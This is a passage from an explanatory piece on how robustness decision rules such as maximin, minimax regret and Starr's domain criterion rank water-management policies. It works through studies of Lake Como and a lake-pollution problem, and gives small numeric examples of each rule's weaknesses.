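For Lake Como, maximin ranks policies in largely the same order as the average and minimax regret, and only the best case gives a very different order. In Adelaide, maximin gives a different ranking from all the others. On the Rhine, the choice between these rules hardly matters for flood damage. An evaluator therefore cannot know in advance which rule's ranking will differ from the rest, but can easily compute several once the simulations are finished.

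Two ranking rules can agree on almost every pair of policies and still rank different policies first. The 19 policies for Lake Como form 171 pairs, so two rules with 98% agreement still order about three pairs differently, and one of those pairs could be the two best policies.

The earlier work on Lake Como that produced the 19 policies also compared several of these rules. McPhail and colleagues summarise it as showing that an analyst who assumes a rule that doesn't match the decision-maker's preferences can underestimate how well the system will perform.

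The rule also matters during training. A designer can optimise policies for separate scenarios and then pick the most robust one, or optimise a robustness rule directly. The first approach works only if at least one of the finished policies is good. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches for two water systems, including a hypothetical Australian reservoir with a neural-network policy. They found that, depending on the rule, the choice of approach could have a large effect when the scenarios covered a wide range of futures.

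### Does the choice of worlds change the ranking?

McPhail, Maier and colleagues later kept the rules fixed and varied the scenarios in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020). They used a standard test problem in which a town releases pollution into a lake, and too much pollution pushes the lake past a tipping point. They compared 4,611 pollution strategies using hundreds of sets of 20 to 100 scenarios. Some sets were spread evenly over the range of possible conditions, some formed four clusters, and others ran from favourable to unfavourable conditions.

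Changing the type of scenario set often changed a strategy's robustness value by more than 10%, but usually had little effect on how the strategies ranked. A harsher set makes most strategies look worse at the same time, much as the 2020 weather raised the expected cost of all three wildfire policies. The location of the scenarios generally mattered more than their number.

Rankings were less stable under the best-case rule. Almost every strategy kept the lake below the pollution limit all the time in some favourable scenario, so many strategies tied and tiny changes altered their order. Rankings based on the shape of the distribution, such as its skewness, were also less stable. McPhail and colleagues caution that the results are probably specific to this problem. They also describe an airport-planning experiment with a different result, in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptable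 one in scenarios with a narrow range of future demand, but worse in scenarios with a wide range.

Policies A and B behave like the airport plans. A ranks first under all four rules if no scenario contains a drought, but adding one drought year reverses the ranking under maximin and minimax regret. All the sets in the lake study used the same limits for natural pollution and the other uncertain inputs, so the study supports rankings based on different samples within agreed limits. It does not show what happens if those limits leave out the conditions that separate the policies.

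### The case for and against maximin

Maximin needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when a 60-year record cannot distinguish a 1-in-50-year drought from a 1-in-200-year one. It also guarantees that a policy will not cost more than its stated maximum, provided that the real world is among those tested and the simulated costs are accurate. McPhail and colleagues recommend more cautious rules when failure would be severe, as when a city runs out of water. In such cases, a mistake about probabilities could do irreversible harm, while the loss from being cautious is limited and known.

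The main objection to maximin is that it ignores a policy's costs outside its worst year. Suppose policy C costs 149 every year, with or without a drought. Maximin ranks C above B, whose highest cost is 150. The town would pay an extra 39 in each ordinary year to save 1 in a drought year. Minimax regret ranks B above C, because C's largest regret against B is 39 and B's largest regret against C is 1.

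A maximin ranking also depends on who chooses the most extreme scenario. Adding one with almost no rain for three years can change which policy ranks first, even if every policy fails in it and their costs differ only slightly. The problem is worse during training, because the optimiser may give up savings in all other scenarios for a tiny improvement in that one. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that including a few extreme scenarios can lead to costly or risky decisions. Defenders of maximin can reply that the fault is in the set of scenarios, and that the evaluator should remove any that no expert finds credible, but judging credibility requires a rough estimate of probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

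Minimax regret has a different weakness, because the order of two policies can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Consider these costs:

| Policy | Wet world | Dry world | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Q | 16 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| R | 4 | 40 | – | 28 |

Q ranks first without R, but adding R makes P rank first, although neither P nor Q has changed and R ranks last. The evaluator should therefore choose the reference policies before seeing the results.

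If the town has a firm limit on what it can afford, the evaluator can instead count the worlds in which each policy stays within that limit. This method is called Starr's domain criterion, and McPhail and colleagues consider it the most suitable when performance means meeting a constraint. It is less extreme than maximin because one terrible world cannot decide the ranking alone, but the result can depend heavily on the limit. With a limit of 115 on average annual cost, policy B passes at all three drought frequencies above and A passes at two. Lowering the limit to 110 reverses the ranking, because A still passes at two and B passes at none.
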